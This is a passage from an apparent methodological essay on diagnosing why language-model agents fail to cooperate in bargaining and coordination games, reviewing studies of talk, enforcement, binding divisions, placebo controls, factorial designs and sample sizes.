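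The last column is the most misleading. Agent 1 demands at least 13 points and agent 2 at least 10, for a total of 23 when only 20 are available, so no recommendation can succeed. An experimenter who saw all four splits fail might rule out a bargaining failure when the agents had an especially severe one. The experimenter could detect the problem by privately asking each agent for the lowest share it would accept, if the agents answered honestly.

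When agents refuse a division, the experimenter can change the fallback to find out why. If agent 1's fallback is cut from 8 to 4 and it now accepts 6, it had refused because 6 was less than what it would get without a deal. If it still refuses, it probably objects to the terms. With language models, it also helps to recommend a plainly bad outcome to some groups, because agents that follow this recommendation as readily as a good one are just obeying the prompt.

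### Agents that do not know each other's limits

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists incompatible beliefs and different notions of fairness as separate obstacles to cooperation. Different notions of fairness can cause problems even when all the agents know each other's payoffs. Agents often have a reason to hide what they know, because an agent that would accept little gets better terms if the other side thinks it needs a lot.

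A fixed division may not cure a failure of this kind. Suppose again that two agents can share 20 points, but each has a private fallback that is equally likely to be 2 or 11. If both fallbacks are 11, no split can satisfy both agents, so they are right to walk away. In each of the other three cases, some split satisfies both. A recommended split of 10 and 10 works only when both fallbacks are 2. A split of 11 and 9 also works when only agent 1 has the high fallback, but it fails whenever agent 2 has it. No fixed split works in more than two of the three cases.

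An experimenter who recommended 10 and 10 would therefore close only a third of the gap, and might blame the rest on a taste for unfair terms. Publishing the true fallbacks would be a better remedy, because the agents could then choose a split that suits each case. Letting them announce their own fallbacks would be much less reliable, since an agent with a fallback of 2 gains by claiming 11 if its partner believes it. The ceiling also has to exclude cases where no deal was possible, or the experimenter will count sensible refusals as failures.

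Private information can waste some of the gains even when agents nearly always agree. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When later agreements were worth less, the delay lost 21 to 34 percent of the surplus that an ideal immediate deal would have produced.

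The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. An experimenter who recorded only agreement rates would miss these contracts and find almost no failure. A model that signs a loss-making contract has a competence problem, and a remedy that made it agree more quickly could make that problem worse.

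Poor bargaining doesn't explain all of the delay either. The benchmark is above one round because even perfectly rational agents sometimes make or refuse an offer to learn what the other side knows. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but captured more of the surplus before any deduction for delay (98.9 percent against 91.0). They seem to have used the extra rounds to find better contracts. Running the same negotiations with the buyer's information made public would show how much of the delay came from secrecy.

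Liang and Xu's results also bear on whether agents from different developers will clash over fairness. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. When models from different companies negotiated, who got more depended on which one was selling, but the overall agreement rate was so high that few of these negotiations could have failed. Agents that tend to divide the surplus differently can apparently still reach agreement if they are willing to make concessions.

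Agents may not benefit from information about others' motives unless they know how to use it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over five issues, such as a project's budget and location, in a series of 20 games. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Since that agent would normally vote no, each of the four honest agents could block a deal by holding out. Every game had at least one possible deal that met all the honest agents' minimum terms.

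After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and these scores were the only information they carried into the next game. They usually identified the saboteur within a few games. Yet in the main comparison, between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, showing agents their scores did not significantly raise agreement, and 47 to 64.5 percent of negotiations still failed. When the prompt also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without any trust information. The same guidance with uninformative scores produced no significant gain, so these agents needed both informative scores and guidance on using them.

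Much of the failure looks like haggling. Without trust scores, agents told to bargain hard rejected 67 to 81 percent of proposals that met their own minimum terms. One agent turned down an acceptable deal in round 8 of 15 because it lacked the agent's top priority and there was still time. This behaviour came partly from their prompt, which instructed them to concede only when the others seemed unlikely to offer more. But the prompt doesn't explain everything, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of the same negotiations without trust scores.

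Sarker and colleagues knew every agent's private scores, so it would be easy to add an arm with a recommended deal that all the honest agents could accept but were free to vote against. If they voted for it, they had been unable to find or settle on acceptable terms. If they kept rejecting it until the last round, they were holding out for more, and a shorter deadline would be a better remedy.

### Mismatches without a dispute

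Agents can fail to coordinate in a bargaining game for reasons other than disagreement over how to divide the gains. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two now old models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, play the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. Each agent had a cooperative or selfish personality, and in some games each sent a message before every choice. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o pairs went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, they improved only slightly. Llama pairs improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them.

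There is only weak evidence that messages gave the agents another chance to argue, as they did for Cooper and colleagues' players. There were only ten runs of each configuration, the intervals were wide, and the effect depended on the language. Llama pairs playing in Vietnamese earned at least as much with messages as without.

GPT-4o pairs almost never match at the start, so they cannot be playing the mixed equilibrium, which would have them match almost half the time. If two copies of a model each choose their own favourite with probability f, they match with probability 2f(1 − f), which is at most 50 percent and only 18 percent when f is 0.9. Two copies that see mirror images of the same game tend to reason in the same way, and the more consistent their choices are, the less often they match.

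The formula also gives 18 percent for f = 0.1, when both agents nearly always defer to each other. These agents have no conflict over the terms, since either would accept its partner's proposal. The rate of matching choices doesn't distinguish them from a pair that insists, so the experimenter should record which option each agent chose. If both agents gave way, they had a coordination failure, not a bargaining failure.

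It would also help to have each agent predict its partner's choice before making its own. An agent that predicts wrongly and then chooses the best reply to its prediction has a problem with its beliefs. In a single game, an agent that correctly predicts B and still chooses A gives up 7 points for nothing, so it has probably misunderstood the payoffs. In a repeated game, it could instead be trying to make its partner give way later. That motive disappears in the last round if both agents know it is the last, so that round is the best place to tell stubbornness from confusion.

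## Controlling for what else a remedy changes

A telephone call between the two doubtful farmers would reassure them, but it would also remind them that spring was coming and the channel was not dug. If they dug it the next day, we couldn't tell whether the reassurance or the reminder had prompted them. Remedies for language models also change more than one thing. Adding a message channel lengthens the prompt, puts an extra step before each choice, and usually brings instructions on how to use the channel. Announcing a fine shows agents which action the experimenter wants. Some remedies combine several changes on purpose. Yadav and colleagues hid three things at once to limit what agents could see, and the contracts in *CoopEval* came with a vote.

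Any of these extras could raise or lower cooperation without affecting the suspected cause. To check, an experimenter needs arms that keep the extras but omit the remedy, or games in which the suspected cause is absent.

### Talk in a game with nothing to fix

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models (Qwen, Granite, Gemma and Falcon) each play against a copy of itself. Each of the 19,200 pairs played ten rounds. In half the pairs, each agent sent its partner one short sentence before every choice.

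The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt or a fourth game called Harmony. In Harmony, two agents that both choose A get 5 each, and two that both choose B get nothing. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 3 and the other gets 1. A is therefore the dominant choice, so an agent gains nothing by defecting, even if it doubts its partner. Both agents also do best when both choose A, so they have no rival deals to argue over. Even an agent that only wanted to finish ahead of its partner would choose A.

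This makes Harmony a negative control, a case in which the suspected cause is absent. If talk works only by removing doubt about the partner, it should change nothing there.

Talk helped about as much in Harmony as in the other games. The table shows the percentage of choices that were A, which is the cooperative action in all four games, and the average points per agent per round. The recovered shares are calculated from the points, with a ceiling of 3 in the first two games and 5 in the others.

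| Game | A, silent | A, talking | Points, silent | Points, talking | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 58.6 | 82.1 | 2.34 | 2.74 | 61% |
| Snowdrift | 61.6 | 84.4 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 70.6 | 89.1 | 3.38 | 4.37 | 61% |
| Harmony | 70.5 | 89.9 | 3.40 | 4.43 | 65% |

Talk closed 65 percent of the gap in Harmony, where agents that understand the payoffs cannot have a coordination failure. So the 61 percent it closed in the Stag Hunt does not by itself show a coordination failure there, although someone who had run only the Stag Hunt would probably have diagnosed one.

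Most of the improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, that hardly responded to the payoffs. Without talk, the agent switched between A and B after every round in 91.5 percent of Qwen's ten-round sequences and 83.2 percent of Granite's. An agent tossing a fair coin would switch after only half the rounds on average. In Harmony, both partners alternated throughout in 591 of 600 silent Qwen pairs. They were usually in step, so they got 5 points each in one round and nothing in the next. No belief about the partner could justify this, so it is best seen as a competence failure.

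Averaged over all models and games, talk cut the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Lorè and colleagues present this steadiness as their main result and don't claim that talk removed any particular cause of failed cooperation.

The results for each model show how to use the control. Each figure is how much talk raised the rate of choosing A, in percentage points.

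| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.8 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Granite | 27.3 | 28.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemma | 10.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Falcon | 9.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Subtracting the Harmony column from the Stag Hunt column leaves almost nothing for any model, so these data show no sign that doubt about the partner kept models from choosing A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, talk raised the rate at which Gemma and Falcon chose A by about 9 points more than it did in Harmony, which suggests that it had an effect specific to the dilemma. The evidence is stronger for Falcon than for Gemma, because Gemma already chose A 93 percent of the time in Harmony without talk, so its rate had little room to rise. The subtraction also assumes that the side effect of talk is equally large in every game, which nobody has checked.

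### Why the alternation stopped

The talking pairs had a much longer prompt than the silent ones. It described messages as tools for influencing the other agent, advised agents to read them critically, and told agents not to disclose which action they would choose. Unlike "stag" in the messages of Madmoun and Lahlou's players, these messages were therefore not supposed to name the sender's next move.

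Another possible explanation is the order of the options. The cooperative action was always labelled A and always listed first. If talk only interrupted the alternation, and the models then settled on the first letter listed, cooperation would rise in all four games. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rerun the games with the labels swapped.

They did test which features of a message mattered for steadiness. They took 38,400 decisions from the talking pairs, kept each game's history fixed, and changed only the text shown just before the choice. They used the model's probability of choosing A in consecutive rounds to calculate how likely it was to change its action. The table shows the reduction in that likelihood for each text, in percentage points, compared with no text. A negative number means the model became less steady.

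| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated sentences | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated sentences, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

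The unrelated sentences were plain facts, such as that the sky is blue and seven is odd. They had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen and as much effect as a real message on Falcon. But when the prompt presented them as the partner's message, all four models became less steady. This placebo is not inert, perhaps because a partner that remarks on the colour of the sky in the middle of a game seems confused or evasive. The choice of placebo therefore greatly affects how useful real messages look. On Qwen, they look 21 points better than the sentences attributed to the partner, but less than 6 points better than the same sentences without attribution.

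Showing Qwen its own message, presented as its partner's, worked as well as showing it the partner's real message. The effect apparently did not depend on information about the partner, though the two messages may well have been similar, since both came from copies of Qwen with nearly the same history.

The replay measures only steadiness, so it doesn't explain why cooperation rose. A message that made an agent defect every time would score well. The replay also starts from histories that earlier messages had already shaped. This may be why the latest message had no effect on Granite, although talk lowered that model's switching by 73.5 points over whole games. A full game with irrelevant messages from the first round would deal with both problems, but Lorè and colleagues did not run one.

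### Hidden messages, with and without notice

A side effect can also make a harmless change look destructive. Besides the ordinary four-player Stag Hunt, El Mir and colleagues ran versions that restricted which players' words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the hub agent saw everyone's words, and the others saw only the hub's. Only some groups knew about the arrangement. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

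| Visible words | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's (broadcast) | 70 | 100 |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Only the hub's, except for the hub (star) | 0 | 80 |

In the ring, agents that were not told about the restriction missed one partner's word in every round, yet every group caught every stag. Missing words alone therefore cannot explain the collapse to 5 percent among agents that knew about the restriction. Two other sets of models also succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of rounds in the ring when they were not told. In the star, missing words may have done some harm, since untold groups succeeded less often than they did with broadcast.

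El Mir and colleagues go further in their abstract, where they say the experiment establishes that agents failed because they reasoned about hidden information. Later in the paper they call this a conjecture, which is fairer, because the told and untold arms also differed in other ways. Told agents were prompted to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The prompt for untold agents left out the number of players and removed hidden players' words and actions from the record of earlier rounds. That removal cannot explain success in the first round, when there was no record yet.

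The broadcast row is a negative control for the notice. Broadcast hides nothing, so telling agents about it should make no difference, yet the told and untold groups are 30 points apart. The ordinary version of the game, in which groups succeeded in 77 percent of rounds, helps locate the cause. Neither its prompt nor the untold broadcast prompt has a notice about visibility, and neither condition removes anything from the record. According to the paper's description, the two prompts differ only in that the ordinary one gives the number of players. Leaving out that number seems to have raised success from 77 to 100 percent, though some of the difference could be luck with only 20 games per arm. Perhaps agents that read about four players think harder about how many of them might let the group down.

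Leaving the number out made sense, because an agent that knew there were four players could have noticed that a word was missing. But then the told arms should have left it out too.

After subtracting the 30-point difference found with broadcast, telling agents about the restriction still accounts for roughly 65 points in the ring and 50 in the star. But this remainder combines the effect of knowing about the restriction with the effect of being asked about safety. Agents had no unseen players to consider with broadcast, but they had one in the ring, so the question could have created the doubt that the experimenters were trying to study. An arm that stated the restriction without asking the question would separate the two effects.

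The wording also affected which models looked cooperative. In the told ring, Llama chose stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for Mixtral and 8 percent for DeepSeek. In the untold ring, all four always chose stag. An experimenter who ran only the told ring might have concluded that Mixtral and DeepSeek were uncooperative, even though both always cooperated under the other prompt.

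### Changes agents know about and changes they do not

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the difference between told and untold arms. A policy is an agent's rule for what to do in each situation it might observe. A pre-policy intervention is a change that agents know about when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention takes effect after they have chosen, without their knowledge, so their policies stay the same.

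The main example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. A firm's automated hiring system can detect only whether an applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, all workers go to university, and the system hires graduates and rejects everyone else.

Suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university. If the hiring system has no information about the lottery, it keeps rejecting people without degrees. We can calculate from the paper's payoffs that graduates then average 3.5 after the cost of university and the rest get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75. If the system does have that information, it can treat a missing degree as bad luck, and the firm does best to hire everybody. Hammond and colleagues find that workers then average 4.25.

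Running the same lottery unannounced shows what the change does while all agents carry on as planned, whereas announcing it shows what happens once they have adapted to the change and to each other's adaptations.

Most remedies are supposed to work by getting agents to adapt to them. A fine cannot deter an agent that does not know about it, so an unannounced fine in a single round cannot show whether temptation keeps agents from cooperating. Restricted visibility can affect agents directly, by withholding words, and indirectly, by worrying agents that know words are missing. The arms in which El Mir and colleagues did not tell agents about the restriction come close to measuring the direct effect alone, while the arms in which they told agents measure both effects together.

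Language models fit this scheme only roughly. They work out each choice from the current prompt instead of settling on a policy beforehand, so it matters whether the prompt describes the change. Repeated rounds blur the distinction further, because an agent that loses 5 points to an unexplained deduction in the first round has some idea of the fine by the second.

Hammond and colleagues also allow a question to have several answers, one for each equilibrium the agents might play. This matters for the Stag Hunt, where an announcement could lead agents to switch from hunting hare to hunting stag without changing the payoff of either action.

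An experimenter can also tell only some of the agents about a remedy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) adds this case to the theory. If a fine binds only one agent, as in the earlier test for doubt, the experimenter could tell only that agent about it in some pairs and both agents in others.

### Building the controls

Four kinds of control follow from these experiments. The table suggests a version of each for the three remedies.

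| Control | For talk | For enforcement | For a binding division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo text | Irrelevant messages of the same length | A notice of the same length about something that leaves payoffs alone | A notice of the same length that names no split |
| Announced but inactive | Agents write messages that they know nobody will receive | A fine too small to change the best choice | The same split, only recommended |
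| Active but unannounced | Some messages withheld without notice | Defections blocked without notice | Winnings pooled without notice |
| No failure to fix | Harmony, with and without talk | Harmony, with and without the fine | Harmony, with and without the split |

A placebo should match the remedy in the number of steps as well as the length of the text. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, did this for pairs of models in which one passes its answer to another. The receiving model ran the same number of times in both arms, but received the message in one and a neutral placeholder in the other. On a database task, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers after receiving messages and only 2 after receiving the placeholder, so a second attempt by itself explains little of the damage. Relabelling the message as unverified output from a tool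 made no detectable difference on the task with enough data to tell. Attribution had a large effect on Qwen in the replay, however, so experimenters should probably test a placebo with and without attribution for each model and task.

Real messages borrowed from elsewhere read more naturally than remarks about the sky. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) describes a test in which a model answering one question received a helper's message about another. Messages about the right question produced more correct answers than borrowed ones in six of seven comparisons. However, the borrowed messages also changed fewer answers overall, so they were not a perfectly matched placebo. They would be even less suitable in a Stag Hunt, because "stag" borrowed from another group still names the right action. Borrowed messages could show whether agents need to hear from their actual partners, but the experiment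 would still need an arm with irrelevant messages.

*When Numbers Start Talking* describes a graded series of placebos. Agents exchanged ordinary language, numbers they had to use as messages, numbers they wrote for no stated purpose, or random numbers from outside the game. In single-round games, agents' actions depended on the numbers that agents had written but not on the random ones, so just seeing digits did not produce the effect. This is evidence that agents used something in each other's numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers helped them cooperate. The effect of messages varied unpredictably from model to model.

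An experimenter can separate the effect of a remedy from the effect of announcing it by announcing an inactive version. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a fine of 1 leaves defection dominant, while a fine of 5 makes cooperation dominant. The experimenter can describe both fines in the same words and collect both as announced. If agents cooperate as often with the fine of 1 as with the fine of 5, they were probably responding to the hint about what the experimenter wanted. When the remedy is talk, the experimenter can have agents write messages that nobody receives. The agents still get the extra step and the chance to think, but no reassurance from their partner.

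An active but unannounced remedy is more useful as a check on the experiment. Suppose software silently replaces every defection with cooperation. The group's payoff rises to its maximum although no agent has become more cooperative, so the experimenter must record what the agents tried to do. In the first round, those attempts should match the baseline. If they don't, the prompts must differ in some way the experimenter overlooked. Experimenters who work with people may be unwilling to hide a rule that affects participants' pay, so this control is mostly limited to software agents.

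The game with no failure to fix should differ from the main game only in its payoffs. *When Numbers Start Talking* includes such a game, Harmony, but it presented the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to agents as penalties to minimise and the other games' payoffs as rewards to maximise. If agents respond differently to talk in Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cause could therefore be the wording rather than the payoffs.

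Agents may also do so well in Harmony that no side effect can raise their results, and Gemma came close to this. A mirrored version avoids the problem by swapping the payoffs of A and B, so that B is dominant and best for both agents. If talk still makes agents choose A more often, it is pushing them towards the label A. If it makes them choose B more often, it is helping them find the better action, whatever its label.

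## Reading the whole pattern of responses

A well-controlled arm shows what one remedy does on its own. This can be a poor guide to the cause of the failure if two causes operate at once, or if either of two remedies would be enough. The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for two experiments.

| Arm | Both causes bind | Either remedy suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 |
| Talk | 12 | 80 |
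| Enforcement | 14 | 82 |
| Talk and enforcement | 85 | 88 |

If doubt and temptation each prevent cooperation, an experimenter who tries the remedies only one at a time would see gains of 2 and 4 points, and might conclude that neither cause matters. If either remedy is enough by itself, the gains would be 70 and 72 points. The experimenter might then report two causes, although a single assurance problem, which responds to both remedies, could produce the same gains.

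The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two remedies differs from the sum of their separate effects:

Y(both) − Y(talk) − Y(enforcement) + Y(baseline).

The interaction is 85 − 12 − 14 + 10 = 69 points when both remedies are needed and 88 − 80 − 82 + 10 = −64 points when either is enough. A positive interaction means that each remedy works better with the other, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. Negative interactions need careful interpretation because success cannot exceed 100 percent. In the second case, the remedies' separate gains of 70 and 72 points add up to 142, but only 90 points were available, so the interaction could not have been higher than −52.

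### When to run every combination

A full factorial design has an arm for every combination of remedies. Two remedies need four arms. Three need eight: the baseline, each remedy alone, each pair, and all three together. With 40 groups in each of those eight arms, the experimenter needs 320 groups.

An experimenter can run fewer arms by starting with only the baseline and the arm with all three remedies. If the agents still fail with all three, they probably lack competence or the remedies are badly made, and there is little point in running the other six arms yet. If they succeed, the experimenter can remove one remedy at a time to see which ones they need. But this plan can miss remedies that substitute for each other, just as adding one at a time can miss remedies that work only together. Where either talk or enforcement suffices, removing talk lowers success only from 88 to 82 percent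 and removing enforcement lowers it only to 80, so both look unnecessary. An experimenter who suspects both kinds of error has to both add and remove remedies singly, which with three remedies already means running all eight arms.

Every group in a factorial design contributes to every comparison, so the estimate of each remedy's average effect is quite precise. But the average can be misleading. Where both causes bind, talk adds 2 points without enforcement and 71 with it, so the average of 36.5 describes neither situation. Measuring the interaction takes four arms, while measuring a single effect takes two, so the interaction's margin of error is about 1.4 times as large. Measuring it equally well takes twice as many groups per arm.

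Experiments on language models often lack the arms needed to calculate an interaction. When Madmoun and Lahlou tested talk on three OpenAI models, the agents could punish each other in both arms, so the result shows the effect of talk among agents that can already punish. The power to punish may matter even when unused, and some agents in the study considered using it. One Mixtral agent decided against punishing because it might start a cycle of retaliation.

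*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of groups of language models with and without a manager, changes one feature at a time. Most of its comparisons start from a standard arrangement with an elected manager and full communication, so its test of whether agents need to see each other's punishments applies only to agents that can talk. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini closed little of the gap under any of the three remedies that Yadav and colleagues tried. Perhaps none of them addressed its problem, or perhaps it needed two at once, and we can't determine which from tests of each remedy alone.

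### Talk and sanctions in a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested talk and sanctions in experiments with people who shared a resource. Players divided tokens between the resource and an outside option with a fixed return. Each player earned more by putting tokens into the resource as long as its return was higher than the outside option's, but when everybody did so, they overused it. Some groups could talk once or before every round, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some talked once and could then impose fines.

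*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises the results for players with 25 tokens each as percentages of the maximum available return.

| Arm | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3 | −3 |
| Talk before every round | 62 | 62 |
| Sanctions | 39 | No gain over baseline |
| One discussion, then sanctions | 85 | 69 |

The four figures do not form a factorial design, because the 62 percent comes from groups that talked before every round, while the combined arm, at 85 percent, had one discussion. Measuring the interaction between discussion and sanctions requires the result for one discussion without sanctions, which is missing. Before fees and fines, the interaction is positive if that result is below 85 − 39 − 3 = 43 percent; after fees and fines, the threshold is 69 percent.

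Ostrom also describes six groups of experienced players who could meet to choose a joint plan and a system of fines. Four groups adopted both and earned 93 percent of the maximum. The two that did not agree earned 56 percent. Those two are a poor stand-in for ordinary groups that talk once, but if one discussion does yield about 56 percent, the effects of talk and sanctions overlap before we subtract the cost of fining and reinforce each other after we subtract it. The 93 percent is also weaker evidence for self-chosen fines than it seems, because the groups that managed to agree may have been more cooperative from the start.

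### A complete set of arms

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, tested four communication conditions, each with and without punishment. Groups of four students played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player had 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar put in the common account paid 40 cents to each member. Some groups could not communicate, while others could exchange numbers, use a chat room, or meet face to face for five minutes before the first round. In half the groups under each condition, players could also pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another player. The table gives averages per player per round, from which the interactions can be calculated.

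| Communication | Contribution without / with punishment | Interaction | Earnings without / with punishment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 / 6.93 | – | 12.85 / 12.52 | – |
| Numbers | 4.68 / 6.72 | −0.14 | 12.89 / 12.48 | −0.08 |
| Chat room | 8.14 / 9.59 | −0.73 | 14.88 / 14.93 | +0.38 |
| Face to face | 9.62 / 9.77 | −2.03 | 15.77 / 15.74 | +0.30 |

For the chat room and face-to-face meetings, the interaction with punishment is negative in contributions and positive in earnings. The −2.03 for face-to-face meetings is largely a ceiling effect, since players who met already contributed 9.62 out of 10. Based on the payoff formula, punishment cost about $1.64 per player per round in silent groups, $0.82 in groups that used the chat room and $0.12 in groups that met. It cost less in groups that talked because they used it less. But adding punishment made no significant difference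 to earnings under any form of communication, so the positive interactions could be due to chance.

The choice of channel matters as much as the choice of remedy. Talk closed 64 percent of the gap in earnings when agents used a chat room, but did nothing when they could exchange only numbers.

Averages over ten rounds also don't show when the second remedy helped. Players used the chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. Punishment added about $2.50 to contributions in rounds 3, 6, 9 and 10, but only about $0.70 in the others. Rounds 3 and 6 came just before a new conversation, and rounds 9 and 10 were the last two, so these were good times to break an agreement. One player cut their contribution from 10 to 0 just before a conversation, then claimed it was a typing error. Apparently, players were still somewhat tempted to break agreements after talking, and punishment restrained them.

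### From a result to a probability

No remedy works in every case of the cause it targets, or in none of the others. An experimenter can allow for this by asking how likely the result would be under each cause. Suppose that coordination failure, defection and bargaining failure are equally likely at the start, and that talk works in 90, 40 and 50 percent of such cases respectively. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a coordination failure after talk works is

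0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.50,

and after talk fails it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.08.

| Probability (percent) | Coordination failure | Defection | Bargaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| After talk works | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| After talk fails | 8 | 50 | 42 |

Even when talk works, a coordination failure is no more likely than the other two causes combined. Talk is only 2.25 times as likely to work when the cause is a coordination failure as when it is defection, because people and language models often cooperate after talking even when they could gain by defecting. We learn more when talk fails, because that is six times as likely under defection as under a coordination failure. This depends on a good channel. If agents read their messages late, so that talk fixes only 60 percent of coordination failures, the probability of a coordination failure is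 still 27 percent after talk fails.

The calculation also depends on which causes the experimenter lists. Suppose we add a fourth cause, doubt and temptation operating together, and talk alone works in only 5 percent of those cases. If all four causes are equally likely before the test and talk fails, the combined cause becomes the most likely, at 44 percent. An experimenter who had left it off the list would have divided that 44 percent among the other three.

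These rates describe whole experiments. "Talk works" might mean that talk closes at least half the gap in a given task, averaged over many groups. Repeating the same task and getting the same result then adds little evidence about the cause, so the experimenter should not multiply by 0.9 again. Results for different remedies can also depend on each other even when the cause is the same. Estimating how often each cause produces the whole pattern, such as "talk fails, enforcement works", is therefore safer than multiplying separate rates.

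### Testing the same agents on known games

An experimenter can estimate the rates by first running the same agents on games of known type, such as ten assurance games, ten dilemmas and ten bargaining games. These would have different payoffs and stories but use the same channel as the main task. The rate for each cause is the share of its games in which talk works, excluding games in which the agents already do well without talk, since those contain no failure to fix.

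The experimenter has to check each game's type from its payoffs. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses language models' behaviour in games to predict how well teams of them will do in scientific work. In one game, ten agents share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to ten units, and the game triples what remains and divides it equally. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses 0.3 from its share of the remainder, while the group as a whole loses 2. Taking the maximum is therefore dominant, so if agents understand the payoffs and care only about their own, any failure to cooperate is defection. The dilemmas and the Stag Hunt that Tewolde and colleagues used would also be suitable, and their code is public.

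Ten games of each type give only rough estimates. If talk works in nine of ten assurance games, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. If it works in four of ten dilemmas, the range is 12 to 74 percent. The true rates could therefore be 60 percent in assurance games and 70 percent in dilemmas, in which case a success would be slight evidence against a coordination failure.

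The agents have to be the same because averages hide large differences between models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, communication raised average cooperation from 59 to 92 percent, but Qwen reached only 62 percent with full communication. The communication channel has to be the same too, since Gemini cooperated 55.5 percent of the time without communication and 31.5 percent when it could send only private messages. Rates from human experiments are no substitute. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a punishment stage raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but did not raise those of language models at any of the sizes tested.

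Rates measured in one setting may not hold in another, even for the same agents. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents shared a fishery and could propose rules and vote on them. Self-governance raised the survival of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. In the harshest setting, the catch alone could not feed all five agents, so the remedy may have stopped working because the best achievable result was lower.

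Language models' training data also contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma and probably very little about the experimenter's own task, so a model given a textbook game may reproduce the textbook answer. The experimenter can reduce this risk by writing the calibration games as versions of the main task, with the same story and rules but payoffs that make the type certain.

### How many trials

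Suppose talk fails in all 20 independent trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.14. By the usual one-sided 95 percent standard, the experimenter can therefore rule out only success rates above 14 percent. Ruling out rates above 5 percent takes 59 trials without a success.

This matters less if the effects are large. Where both causes prevent cooperation, 20 groups per arm would estimate the 69-point interaction to within about 29 points, enough to show that the remedies reinforce each other. But the experimenter would need about 3,800 groups per arm to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing talk's 12 percent from the baseline's 10 percent. It is better to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and choose the number of groups accordingly.

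The trials must also be independent. Rounds within a trial can't be counted as separate trials, because a pair that quarrels in the first round is likely to keep quarrelling. If the correlation between any two rounds of the same trial is 0.8, then 20 trials of ten rounds contain as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 24 independent rounds. Bochet and colleagues had 480 individual contributions in their baseline arm, from 12 groups of four over ten rounds, but their main tests treat these as 12 observations, one per group.

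Even separate trials of a language model can be near copies of each other. In Harmony, nearly all of Lorè and colleagues' silent Qwen pairs alternated throughout, so hundreds more runs with the same prompt would have added almost no information. An experimenter who wants to draw general conclusions about a model's behaviour should vary the wording, the order of the options and the payoffs, and count each version as one observation.

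### Two agents and one server budget

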